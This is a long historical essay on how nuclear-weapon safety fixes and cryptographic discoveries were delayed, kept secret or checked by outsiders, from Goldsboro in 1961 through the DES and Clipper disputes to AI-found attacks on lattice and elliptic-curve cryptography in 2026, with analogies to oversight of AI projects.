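On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each roughly 250 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The crew had left both set to "safe", but the forces of the crash triggered steps that normally required a person. Both bombs began the sequence that leads to detonation, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014).

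One of the two bombs in the 1961 Goldsboro accident landed intact after its parachute opened. Parker Jones, who supervised a weapon-safety group at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a secret 1969 memo. He wrote that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did nothing in the air and that the aircraft's break-up had defeated two more, leaving a single low-voltage switch. If that switch had shorted, he wrote, the result would have been "bad news – in spades", a line quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The other bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The impact moved its arming switch to "armed", according to History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, but it also damaged the switch, according to Free Government Information.

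The kind of short circuit Jones feared was quite possible. In 1962, personnel at an overseas base unloaded four bombs from an aircraft and found their safety switches in the armed position. Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut, which had connected a disused heating circuit to an arming line. William Stevens, who later ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, notes in his history of the laboratory's work on safety, security and control, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), that the Pentagon did not count this as an accident. He also writes that before the Goldsboro crash, Sandia had designed a modification that would have made the bombs behave better in a crash, but the Air Force had not finished installing the kits.

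The public learned little of this for half a century. Jones wrote his memo to correct a popular account of the accident that, among other errors, overstated the bomb's power, according to *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) on the nuclear-history blog Restricted Data. His corrections were secret, so the public still had the inaccurate account. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and used it in his 2013 book *Command and Control*, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013). Even in an internal history written forty years after the crash, Stevens could give only a short official summary of the accident in the less secret of his two versions.

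### The 1968 safety criteria

Two more B-52 crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, set off the conventional explosives in some of the bombs and scattered plutonium. The Pentagon stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock after the Thule crash, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

That spring Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the Pentagon dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission on weapons, set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them:

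| Situation before launch | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion over the weapon's lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions | 1 in 1 million per accident |
| Conventional explosive detonates at one point | 1 in 1 million that the nuclear yield exceeds 4 pounds of TNT |

The last limit exists because a bomb's plutonium core sits inside a shell of conventional explosive, which has to go off evenly all around to squeeze the core. A bullet or a fire would more likely set off the explosive at one point, and the design itself has to prevent a significant nuclear yield if that happens.

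The older requirement had been one in a million, but it didn't specify whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Walske saw the political danger in that ambiguity. If it meant per weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk was one in 100. At one in a billion per weapon, the national risk would be one in 100,000. Stevens writes that Walske had begun discussing the change with Sandia in 1967, before the Thule crash, so the crash can't have been the only reason for it.

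The accident limit was harder to meet because it required a weapon to stay safe in fires and crashes that its designers had not foreseen in detail, when its parts might be melting or broken. The limits excluded explosions caused by the signals meant to operate the weapon, so they did not guard against deliberate use. The limits were written for new weapons, and Walske told the commission he understood that they would not increase development times or costs. He did not order the armed forces to repair or withdraw the thousands of weapons they already had.

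### How Sandia met them

Sandia's engineers couldn't crash a million bombs to see whether one would explode, and they found that they couldn't predict what an old weapon's wiring would do in a fire. Heat can char a circuit board until its insulation conducts electricity, and melted solder can reconnect a broken circuit. Their solution, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, was to make the weapon's safety depend on a few parts they could test thoroughly.

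Sandia's engineers began by enclosing the electrical parts essential to detonation in an "exclusion region" behind barriers. As long as the barriers hold, stray electricity from a damaged cable, a lightning strike or an aircraft's wiring can't reach those parts.

The weapon still has to work when someone intends to use it, so the barrier has small gaps, each guarded by a device called a strong link. The two strong links are switches that normally stay open and block the current. One closes only after a person has entered the right instruction, and the other only after the weapon senses motion that matches its proper flight, such as a particular acceleration or spin. Both would stay open if the bomb were burning on a runway, because it would receive neither the instruction nor the motion.

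The instruction is a "unique signal", a particular pattern of pulses. According to *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992), its purpose is to communicate an intent to detonate in a way that an accident is highly unlikely to imitate. Older bombs could be armed with a simple 28-volt current, which is easy to produce by accident because aircraft are full of 28-volt wiring. Sandia deliberately kept the unique signal system separate from the secret codes that stop an unauthorized person from using a weapon.

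A fire that lasted long enough could destroy the barrier or the strong links. The engineers therefore added a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links. It can be a capacitor that stores the electrical charge for the detonators. The weak link sits close to the strong links so that it heats up with them and disables the weapon before the fire gets through the protection.

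Tests gave the engineers confidence that one strong link would fail to isolate the weapon in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same accident is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which meets Walske's limit. The calculation depends on independence, which is why the two links respond to different signals. If an accident that defeated the first link also defeated the second one time in ten, the chance of both failing would be one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

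The first weapon with the new system, the B61-5 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. The aging F-4 fighters that carried it for NATO could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the ground crew should send the signal as late as possible before takeoff. The Air Force instead used a switch on the bomb to bypass the strong link, and kept the bombs on alert that way. By the arithmetic above, their protection fell from about one in a million to one in a thousand, although they still counted as weapons with modern safety features.

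### The Fowler letter

Sandia's managers did not always welcome safety warnings. In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at the laboratory's California branch, wrote a memo on the need for reform. Managers recalled it and told him to support his views with specific cases. He wrote a longer version, but his department manager, Bob Peurifoy, refused to approve it for publication. Peurifoy would later become the laboratory's most persistent advocate for safety. A vice president, Jack Howard, had the report circulated to selected reviewers anyway. In February 1968 Howard invited Brumleve to what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety, and then created the department that Stevens led.

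Peurifoy became director of weapon development in September 1973 and read the accident reports. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk. Many sat on bombers and fighters ready to take off at short notice, where they were most likely to be caught in a fire or crash. He proposed fitting the older bombs with the new safety system.

Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal on 1 February 1974, and their reactions ranged from indifference to opposition. Two vice presidents argued that a refit would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Peurifoy and his own vice president, Glenn Fowler, then briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons program at the Atomic Energy Commission, but he didn't act either.

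Fowler put the warning in a letter to Graves on 15 November 1974. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reprints the letter in an appendix. He recommended that over the next ten years the government refit or retire seven types of aircraft-delivered weapon and replace four others. Until then, he wanted the commission to tell the secretary of defense about the risk and to recommend keeping these weapons on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required.

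Everything in the letter had already come up in briefings. But an official can later claim to have misunderstood a briefing, and that is much harder with a letter on file. Peurifoy recalled that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because officials had lost their plausible deniability. Don Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who was now the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, was furious. According to Schlosser, Cotter told the engineers that the stockpile belonged to the Pentagon and that the Pentagon thought it was safe.

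### Fifteen years of delay

The Pentagon and the energy agency that had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission responded to the letter with a joint study of the whole stockpile. Stevens thought the study's technical work was excellent, but that demanding detailed studies of every weapon was mostly a way to delay. Meanwhile Stan Spray, who led Sandia's tests, took burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings to show how circuits failed. About 5,000 people had seen them by 1990.

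The military had serious reasons to resist. Bombers on alert had to take off before Soviet missiles could reach them, and every extra step for the crew took time. Even the three weapons laboratories accepted that safety had to be balanced against readiness. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) gives that balance as the goal of their joint recommendations. Refits also competed with new weapons for a limited budget, and the money usually went to new weapons.

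Some safety features also made weapons less powerful. The laboratories had developed an insensitive explosive that is far less likely than the older kind to go off in a fire or crash and scatter plutonium, but it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. When the Navy was designing the W88 warhead for its Trident II missile in 1983, using the safer explosive would have meant losing one of the missile's eight warheads, about a tenth of its range, or some explosive power. The Navy kept the older explosive after being advised that the safety gain would be small because submarines and their bases were well isolated.

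Advocates could also face personal consequences. Marvin Gustavson, a physicist at Livermore, argued for years for stronger controls against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. When a government committee toured NATO's nuclear sites in the late 1960s, the military refused to let him enter the theater. Stevens, who went on the trip, writes that people openly attributed the refusal to Gustavson's advocacy. Gustavson could still work at his laboratory, but he couldn't see how soldiers handled the weapons in the field.

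The engineers had much more success with new weapons, because those needed Sandia's approval. Peurifoy and Stevens refused to sign releases for new designs that lacked the modern system, but they had no such power over weapons the military already had. A safety team in a state-run AI project could be in the same position if new models needed its approval but it had no say over models the military was already using.

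This did not change after two accidents in one week of September 1980. On the 15th, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Three days later, a worker at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket that fell down the shaft and pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The missile exploded early the next morning. The explosion killed one airman, injured 21 other people, and threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

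The Damascus accident was more spectacular, and the Reagan administration announced the following year that it would retire the aging Titan II. The fire at Grand Forks was closer to what Fowler had warned about. The weapons on that bomber included SRAM-A missiles, which lacked the modern safety system. The Air Force kept SRAM-As on alert for almost ten more years.

### How the missiles came off alert

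Peurifoy became a vice president in 1983 but still had no authority over the Air Force. Outside reviews gradually gave him allies. In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark, a former national security adviser, called it "distressing" that the government had known how to improve safety in 1973 and had begun modifying weapons only in 1984. In 1988 Peurifoy helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had also worked at the White House, to lead another review for the Energy Department. Moe's panel warned that attention to safety had declined. The department had no permanent head for nuclear weapons for more than three years before October 1990, so the laboratory often lacked a strong official to argue its case.

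Peurifoy got a lucky break in the spring of 1989, when Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia and listened to him for half an hour. Glenn took the problem to Energy Secretary James Watkins, who asked Moe to brief him and said he would raise it with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. A year later, *The Washington Post* published a series of articles about the dangers. Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert on 8 June 1990, fifteen and a half years after Fowler's letter.

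That June the House Armed Services Committee also sought an independent review of the stockpile from three physicists: Sidney Drell of Stanford; John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory; and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley. All three had advised the government for years and had access to the classified information, but none belonged to the program they were reviewing.

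They reported in December 1990, with a classified section on individual weapons. According to the report that the House Armed Services Committee published, 52% of the stockpile had the modern electrical system around the beginning of 1990, and only 25% had the insensitive explosive. The share with the electrical system had been zero before 1977, so it had grown by an average of four percentage points a year. At that rate, the last weapons without it would have left the stockpile in about 2002.

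The panel found no technical reason for the delay and recommended the electrical system for every weapon. Military officers dominated the existing safety committees, and the panel worried that they could damage their careers by objecting to a weapon their own service wanted. It proposed "red teams" of experts from outside a weapon's design team, who would look for flaws and could take unresolved disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. In any such dispute, the people responsible for the weapon would have to show that it was safe.

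The panel was less successful with the Trident II missile. It asked the government to reconsider the explosive in the W88 warhead and the missile's easily detonated fuel, but the Navy kept the design.

Retirements solved much of the rest of the problem. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all US bombers off alert and ordered the withdrawal of most shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written by arms-control advocates, reported by 1995 that retirements had done much to resolve the panel's concerns and that every weapon planned for the stockpile under the START II treaty was fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion.

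### What changed officials' minds

*Tribute preview* (2019), a collection honoring Peurifoy, lists what it took to remove the last weapons he considered unsafe: twelve years, more than 5,000 people briefed, two high-level reviews and one journalist's exposé. The removal took longer than twelve years if one counts from Fowler's letter. The list doesn't show which factor mattered most.

Without the engineers' evidence, neither Glenn nor the reviewers would have had a case. But Fowler had presented the main argument in 1974, so the evidence alone can't explain a decision in 1990. The accidents of 1980 and Peurifoy's promotion can't explain it either. Drell's panel reported six months after Cheney's order, so it could make the change more permanent but could not have caused it.

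The decision came after people outside Sandia's chain of command took the warning to someone who could order the Air Force to act. Glenn was especially useful because he could reach a cabinet secretary and the Pentagon could not fire him. The articles then made inaction embarrassing. Stevens attributes the decision partly to perseverance and knowledge of how the system really worked, and partly to good fortune and a leak to the press. Peurifoy reportedly helped the *Post*, although he mostly worked within the system and told Schlosser he regretted not being braver.

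The Cold War was also ending. The Berlin Wall had fallen seven months before Cheney's order, and keeping missiles on alert seemed less urgent. We can't tell whether he would have given the same order in 1984, so the case may not apply to an AI project that a government set up to beat China. AI safety researchers might also find it harder to persuade officials than Spray did, because he could show a general a burned circuit board, and the Pentagon had already adopted a numerical standard that the old weapons failed to meet.

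### Did the system work?

No accident with an American nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons and Related Nuclear Test Requirements*, told Congress in 1990 that the weapons' nuclear safety record "has been perfect". Arguably, this shows that the system worked. Bombs had several safeguards so that one could hold when others failed, as happened at Goldsboro. The laboratories looked for problems without waiting for a disaster, the military mostly handled its weapons with great care, and the safer designs did come into use.

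Drell and his colleagues also praised the record, but they thought luck had contributed to it. At Goldsboro, the impact that armed one bomb also damaged its switch. At Grand Forks, the outcome depended on the wind. Because of the delay, the country kept taking such chances for years after Sandia knew how to reduce them.

The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is also limited evidence that the weapons were safe. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would have been 0.91^32, or about 5%. The record can therefore rule out only risks of roughly 9% or more per accident, while Walske's limit was one in a million. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because some of the early accidents involved bombs without their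 nuclear cores installed, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Only people with access to the designs and the wreckage could tell how close the other accidents had come to one.

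## Cryptographers outside the NSA, 1975–2026

Almost everyone who could judge the safety of a nuclear weapon worked for the government or held a clearance from it. Cryptography, the study of codes, was much the same in the early 1970s, when most American experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects the US government's own. Over the next thirty years, a research community grew up in universities and companies despite the NSA's attempts to restrain it, and by 2001 the government was adopting ciphers designed by outsiders. The dispute over secrecy returned in December 2026. This time the new discoveries came from AI companies, which made them with models that nobody else could use.

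### The key length of DES

In March 1975 the National Bureau of Standards published a cipher that IBM had designed. It became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in January 1977, and banks soon relied on it. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, and an eavesdropper who tries every possible key will eventually find the right one. DES had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities.

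Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford thought that was too few. They described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys per second, that would try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated it would cost $20 million, too much for most criminals but not for an intelligence agency. Officials replied that it would cost far more. Critics also distrusted the cipher's "S-boxes", the tables it uses to scramble data, because IBM had consulted the NSA about them and wouldn't explain how it had chosen them.

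The critics were right about the key. An NSA historian later wrote, in an account since declassified, that the agency tried to get IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so losing eight bits made DES 256 times easier to break by that method. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. But the critics' suspicion of the S-boxes was wrong, for a reason IBM kept secret until the 1990s.

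### Letters and secrecy orders

In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other securely. Under the new scheme, each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another secret for decrypting them. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical version, known as RSA, the following year.

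In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that published much of the cryptography research done outside the agency. He warned that publishing this research, or presenting it at conferences attended by foreigners, could violate weapons export rules, which covered technical data on cipher equipment. He didn't mention his employer. The NSA said he had acted on his own, and the Senate intelligence committee later accepted that.

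The letter slowed researchers down even though it had no official force. MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper for several months while lawyers studied the rules. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but worried about the students due to speak at a conference that October, so Hellman presented their papers. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to censor such research would be unconstitutional. Researchers didn't learn of that opinion until 1980.

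The government had a clearer legal power over patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a cipher device. In April 1978 he received an order under the Invention Secrecy Act that made it a crime for him to discuss his invention. His chancellor protested, newspapers took up the story, and the government withdrew the order in June. Four inventors in Seattle received an order that spring for a voice scrambler they had developed with their own money. The government did not withdraw that order until October.

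The NSA could also try to gain control of research by funding it. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it wouldn't fund part of his research because the NSA wanted to. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency could then classify his results. The foundation eventually funded him. A university AI safety researcher could face the same choice if a defense agency offered to replace her civilian grant.

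### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, took the unusual step of arguing his case publicly in a January 1979 speech. He said that open research could harm the country by exposing weaknesses in American codes or by prompting foreign governments to replace codes that the NSA could already read. He asked researchers for restraint and suggested that Congress might otherwise need to restrict publication.

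The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as fully as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish even if the committee advised against it.

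Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA hadn't demonstrated any harm from open research and that an agency whose job is eavesdropping shouldn't review work that protects people from eavesdroppers. Supporters thought the scheme was better than a law because it let the NSA warn an author about a danger she couldn't have known about, but left the decision to publish with her. Some researchers sent in papers, but the practice faded during the 1980s as the field grew and more of the work took place abroad.

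A secrecy order in January 1987 showed how hard the research had become to contain. At the Army's request, the patent office imposed the order on a method for proving identity that Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had already presented at conferences in several countries. The method was a form of zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that she knows a secret without revealing it. The government withdrew the order within days, reportedly with the NSA's help.

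### What the secret agencies already knew

In December 1997 GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, revealed that its staff had invented public-key cryptography first. James Ellis, who died a few weeks before the announcement, had described the idea in 1970. Clifford Cocks worked out essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the method that Diffie and Hellman would publish in 1976.

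Secrecy denied GCHQ's researchers credit for public-key cryptography, but the public lost less than one might expect, because outsiders rediscovered the idea within six years. GCHQ lost something too. It found little use for the method, which was slow on the computers of the time, and seems to have missed one of the most valuable applications, the digital signature, which lets anyone check who wrote a message. Diffie and Hellman saw it because they were thinking about electronic business between strangers.

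The secret about DES lasted longer. In 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published a powerful method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the outputs differ. Some output differences are more common than others, and the pattern reveals information about the key. The method broke several ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well.

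In 1994, Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, disclosed that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's S-boxes to withstand it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the S-box design would have revealed the attack and reduced the American lead over other countries in cryptography.

So people with secret knowledge had made the standard safer in one respect while the NSA was weakening it in another, and outsiders couldn't tell the two kinds of change apart. Their suspicion was reasonable, but IBM couldn't answer it without revealing the secret. For 16 years the secret knowledge protected DES users, while designers who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis kept publishing ciphers that left their users exposed to it. One was FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced in 1987.

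### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip for encrypting telephone calls that would let the police listen when they had legal authority. The NSA had designed the chip, called Clipper, and its classified cipher, Skipjack. Each chip had its own permanent key. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, the government would split that key in two and give each half to a different agency, so that neither could listen alone.

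For each call, the two phones set up a temporary key. The sender's chip then transmitted a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number, a checksum, and the temporary key, which was encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with a wiretap could read the serial number, obtain both halves of the permanent key, and decrypt the temporary one. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip decrypted a call only if the block's checksum was correct.

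Since nobody outside could inspect Skipjack, the government invited five experts to examine it in secret. They were Ernest Brickell of Sandia, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the technology company BBN, David Maher of AT&T, and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. In July 1993 they reported finding no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking the cipher. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than that of DES. They calculated that if computing costs halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years (24 × 1.5) before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

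The panel had only weeks, so it ran some of its own tests but relied heavily on the NSA's earlier evaluation. It called its report interim and postponed its review of the escrow system.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the problem in that system in 1994. He didn't have access to Skipjack's design, but he experimented with the inputs and outputs of prototype cards, supplied by the NSA, that used the same escrow method. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a block of random data would pass the check about once in 65,536 attempts. A user could try random blocks on her own card until it accepted one, then send that block with her message. The recipient's chip would decrypt the message normally, but the police would find nothing usable in the block.

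On the prototype, finding such a block took about 42 minutes on average, which is too slow for a telephone call but tolerable for a file or an email. A 32-bit checksum would have increased the average to about five years, but the designers had little room for one because the serial number, the encrypted key and the existing checksum already filled the 128-bit block.

The government had promised that Clipper would give users strong encryption only if the police could get in, and Blaze had shown that users could get the encryption while keeping the police out. The NSA didn't dispute the flaw but considered it impractical to exploit. Defenders of Clipper could also point out that a determined criminal might encrypt her message with another program before it reached the chip. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page. Clipper was already unpopular with technology companies and civil-liberties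 groups, and few people outside the government bought the phones. Blaze's discovery damaged it further, though it would probably have failed anyway.

In 1998 the government declassified Skipjack, so any cryptographer could examine it. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found an attack slightly faster than trying every key, but it worked only on a version that scrambled the data 31 times instead of the full 32. This result was consistent with the panel's verdict, but it also showed how narrow the security margin was, which the panel hadn't reported.

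| Reviewers | What they could examine | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Five cleared experts, 1993 | Skipjack's secret design and the NSA's evaluation of it | No significant risk of a shortcut |
| Blaze, 1994 | A working card, without the cipher's design | A way around the escrow system |
| Public researchers, from 1998 | Skipjack's full design | An attack on 31 of its 32 rounds |

Blaze found the flaw without seeing the classified algorithm, but he needed a card that ran it. An outside AI researcher who can query a model but can't see its weights or training data is in a similar position. She may find a way around the safeguards, but she can't check a cleared panel's conclusions about the model itself.

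### How outsiders won, and where they still couldn't see

In 1997 the government began a competition to replace DES. It invited designs from anywhere in the world and published them for anyone to attack. The winner, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001, and in 2003 the NSA approved it for protecting Top Secret information.

Cryptographers outside the NSA had several advantages. They needed only paper and ordinary computers, companies wanted their results, and colleagues abroad could publish what Americans could not. Court rulings also made it harder for the government to treat publication as an export. Even if the NSA had kept all its old secrets, it could not have stopped a graduate student from finding a new method.

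Openness had limits even then. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a hidden key for predicting its output, but they could not prove that anyone had. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had engineered the weakness.

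### An AI discovery that outsiders could check

By 2026 AI models were finding weaknesses that human experts had missed. In July, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the company's model Mythos took 60 hours to improve on the best known attack against HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Publishing the attack posed little danger because HAWK was still only a candidate for a standard.

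Anthropic's next results concerned standards that organizations were already adopting. A large quantum computer would break RSA and similar methods, so NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November Anthropic privately shared its findings with several academic cryptographers. It also sent drafts to the US government.

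Before the papers came out, rumors spread that an AI company could break most modern encryption, and cryptocurrency investors grew nervous. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a draft, posted a reassurance that the result didn't affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me".

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers and the new Cryptography Incident Review Group released its own assessment. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the group consisted of 21 independent cryptographers. Many of them had learned of the findings after a workshop at MIT that month.

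CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the main result was important in theory but harmless in practice. The lattices in the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards consist of several components, each of size *n*. If the number of components is fixed, the new quantum attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But both standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components, which greatly increases the computation the attack needs. Even against the smallest versions, it would need many more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks, though also impractical, would need vastly less computation.

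The group itself used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the resources it would require. It expected further improvements soon and advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum systems, choose the highest security level they could support, and make each cipher easy to replace. It could make this forecast and give this advice with some confidence because it had access to the underlying mathematics.

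Experts disagreed about what the result meant for the future. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, who saw no reason to panic and thought the only way to earn trust in a cipher was to have the best AI models attack it. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas worried that rapid progress in AI mathematics might turn a theoretical weakness into a usable one. Anthropic said it now had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind these standards use.

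The group couldn't check one claim, Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly its models had searched. The group therefore asked AI companies to publish which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent on each.

### An AI discovery that they could not check

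On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It did not name the companies or the systems. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

That day, the NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks that the discoveries and quantum computing together were a "significant threat" and that they should speed up their upgrades immediately. But in a joint statement the same day with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

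Both statements could be true. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, which CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". An agency that must keep its secrets for decades has to hurry even if nobody can read its messages today. But a hospital or a bank couldn't tell from the two statements how quickly it needed to act.

Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare handles a large share of internet traffic, was among those who knew details they could not yet share. "No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

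NIST added a short statement on 3 December saying that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promising an earlier date for retiring the older ones, but it named no vulnerable algorithm. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that this confidence seems to cover only the research Anthropic had published.

Outsiders had to guess. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method protecting web traffic, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted replaced that someone might have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers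 also use for weaknesses that nobody can yet exploit. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. No official source had confirmed any of these accounts by 4 December.

Most academic cryptographers stayed silent. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Much like cleared advisers, they depend for information on the people whose claims they would be checking, even if they never applied for a clearance.

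### How long should the secret last?

Security researchers often give a software company a few months to fix a flaw before they publish it. There is a strong case for similar restraint with attacks on today's cryptography. A published attack could help criminals and foreign governments immediately, while replacing the cryptography in every bank, phone and power station takes years. Defenders also already know to move to post-quantum systems, and they can do so without learning exactly how the old ones fail.

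The delay is difficult because the secret would have to last about nine years if it were kept until everyone had upgraded. A June 2026 memo from the White House budget office gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. Secrecy also does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

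It might also fail much sooner. Public researchers took 16 years to rediscover what IBM knew about DES, but AI models may make such rediscovery much faster. The NSA's announcement also referred to more than one company. Thieves could obtain such knowledge without doing any mathematics. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five levels on a widely used security scale. Reuters could not verify the report.

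Outside review of the attack would help defenders decide what to replace first. An organization that uses RSA in one system and elliptic curves in another can't upgrade everything at once, and Soghoian fears that rushed changes made in a panic will take down important systems. Outsiders might also find that the attack is weaker or stronger than its discoverers think.

The NSA's judgement is harder to accept on trust because the agency protects American systems but also benefits when foreign ones are weak. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses and was using them. He has no evidence that it was, and only people with access to the agency's secrets could answer. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers, but he thinks the procedure favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics itself.

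A zero-knowledge proof, the kind of proof the Army tried to suppress in 1987, would allow some checking without publishing the attack. In March 2026 Google published estimates of the resources a quantum computer would need for an attack relevant to cryptocurrencies. Sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) explains that Google withheld the design and supplied a zero-knowledge proof that let others verify the claim. A similar proof might confirm that the undisclosed attack exists and how much computing it needs, but it would have to identify the vulnerable system, which would tell attackers where to look.

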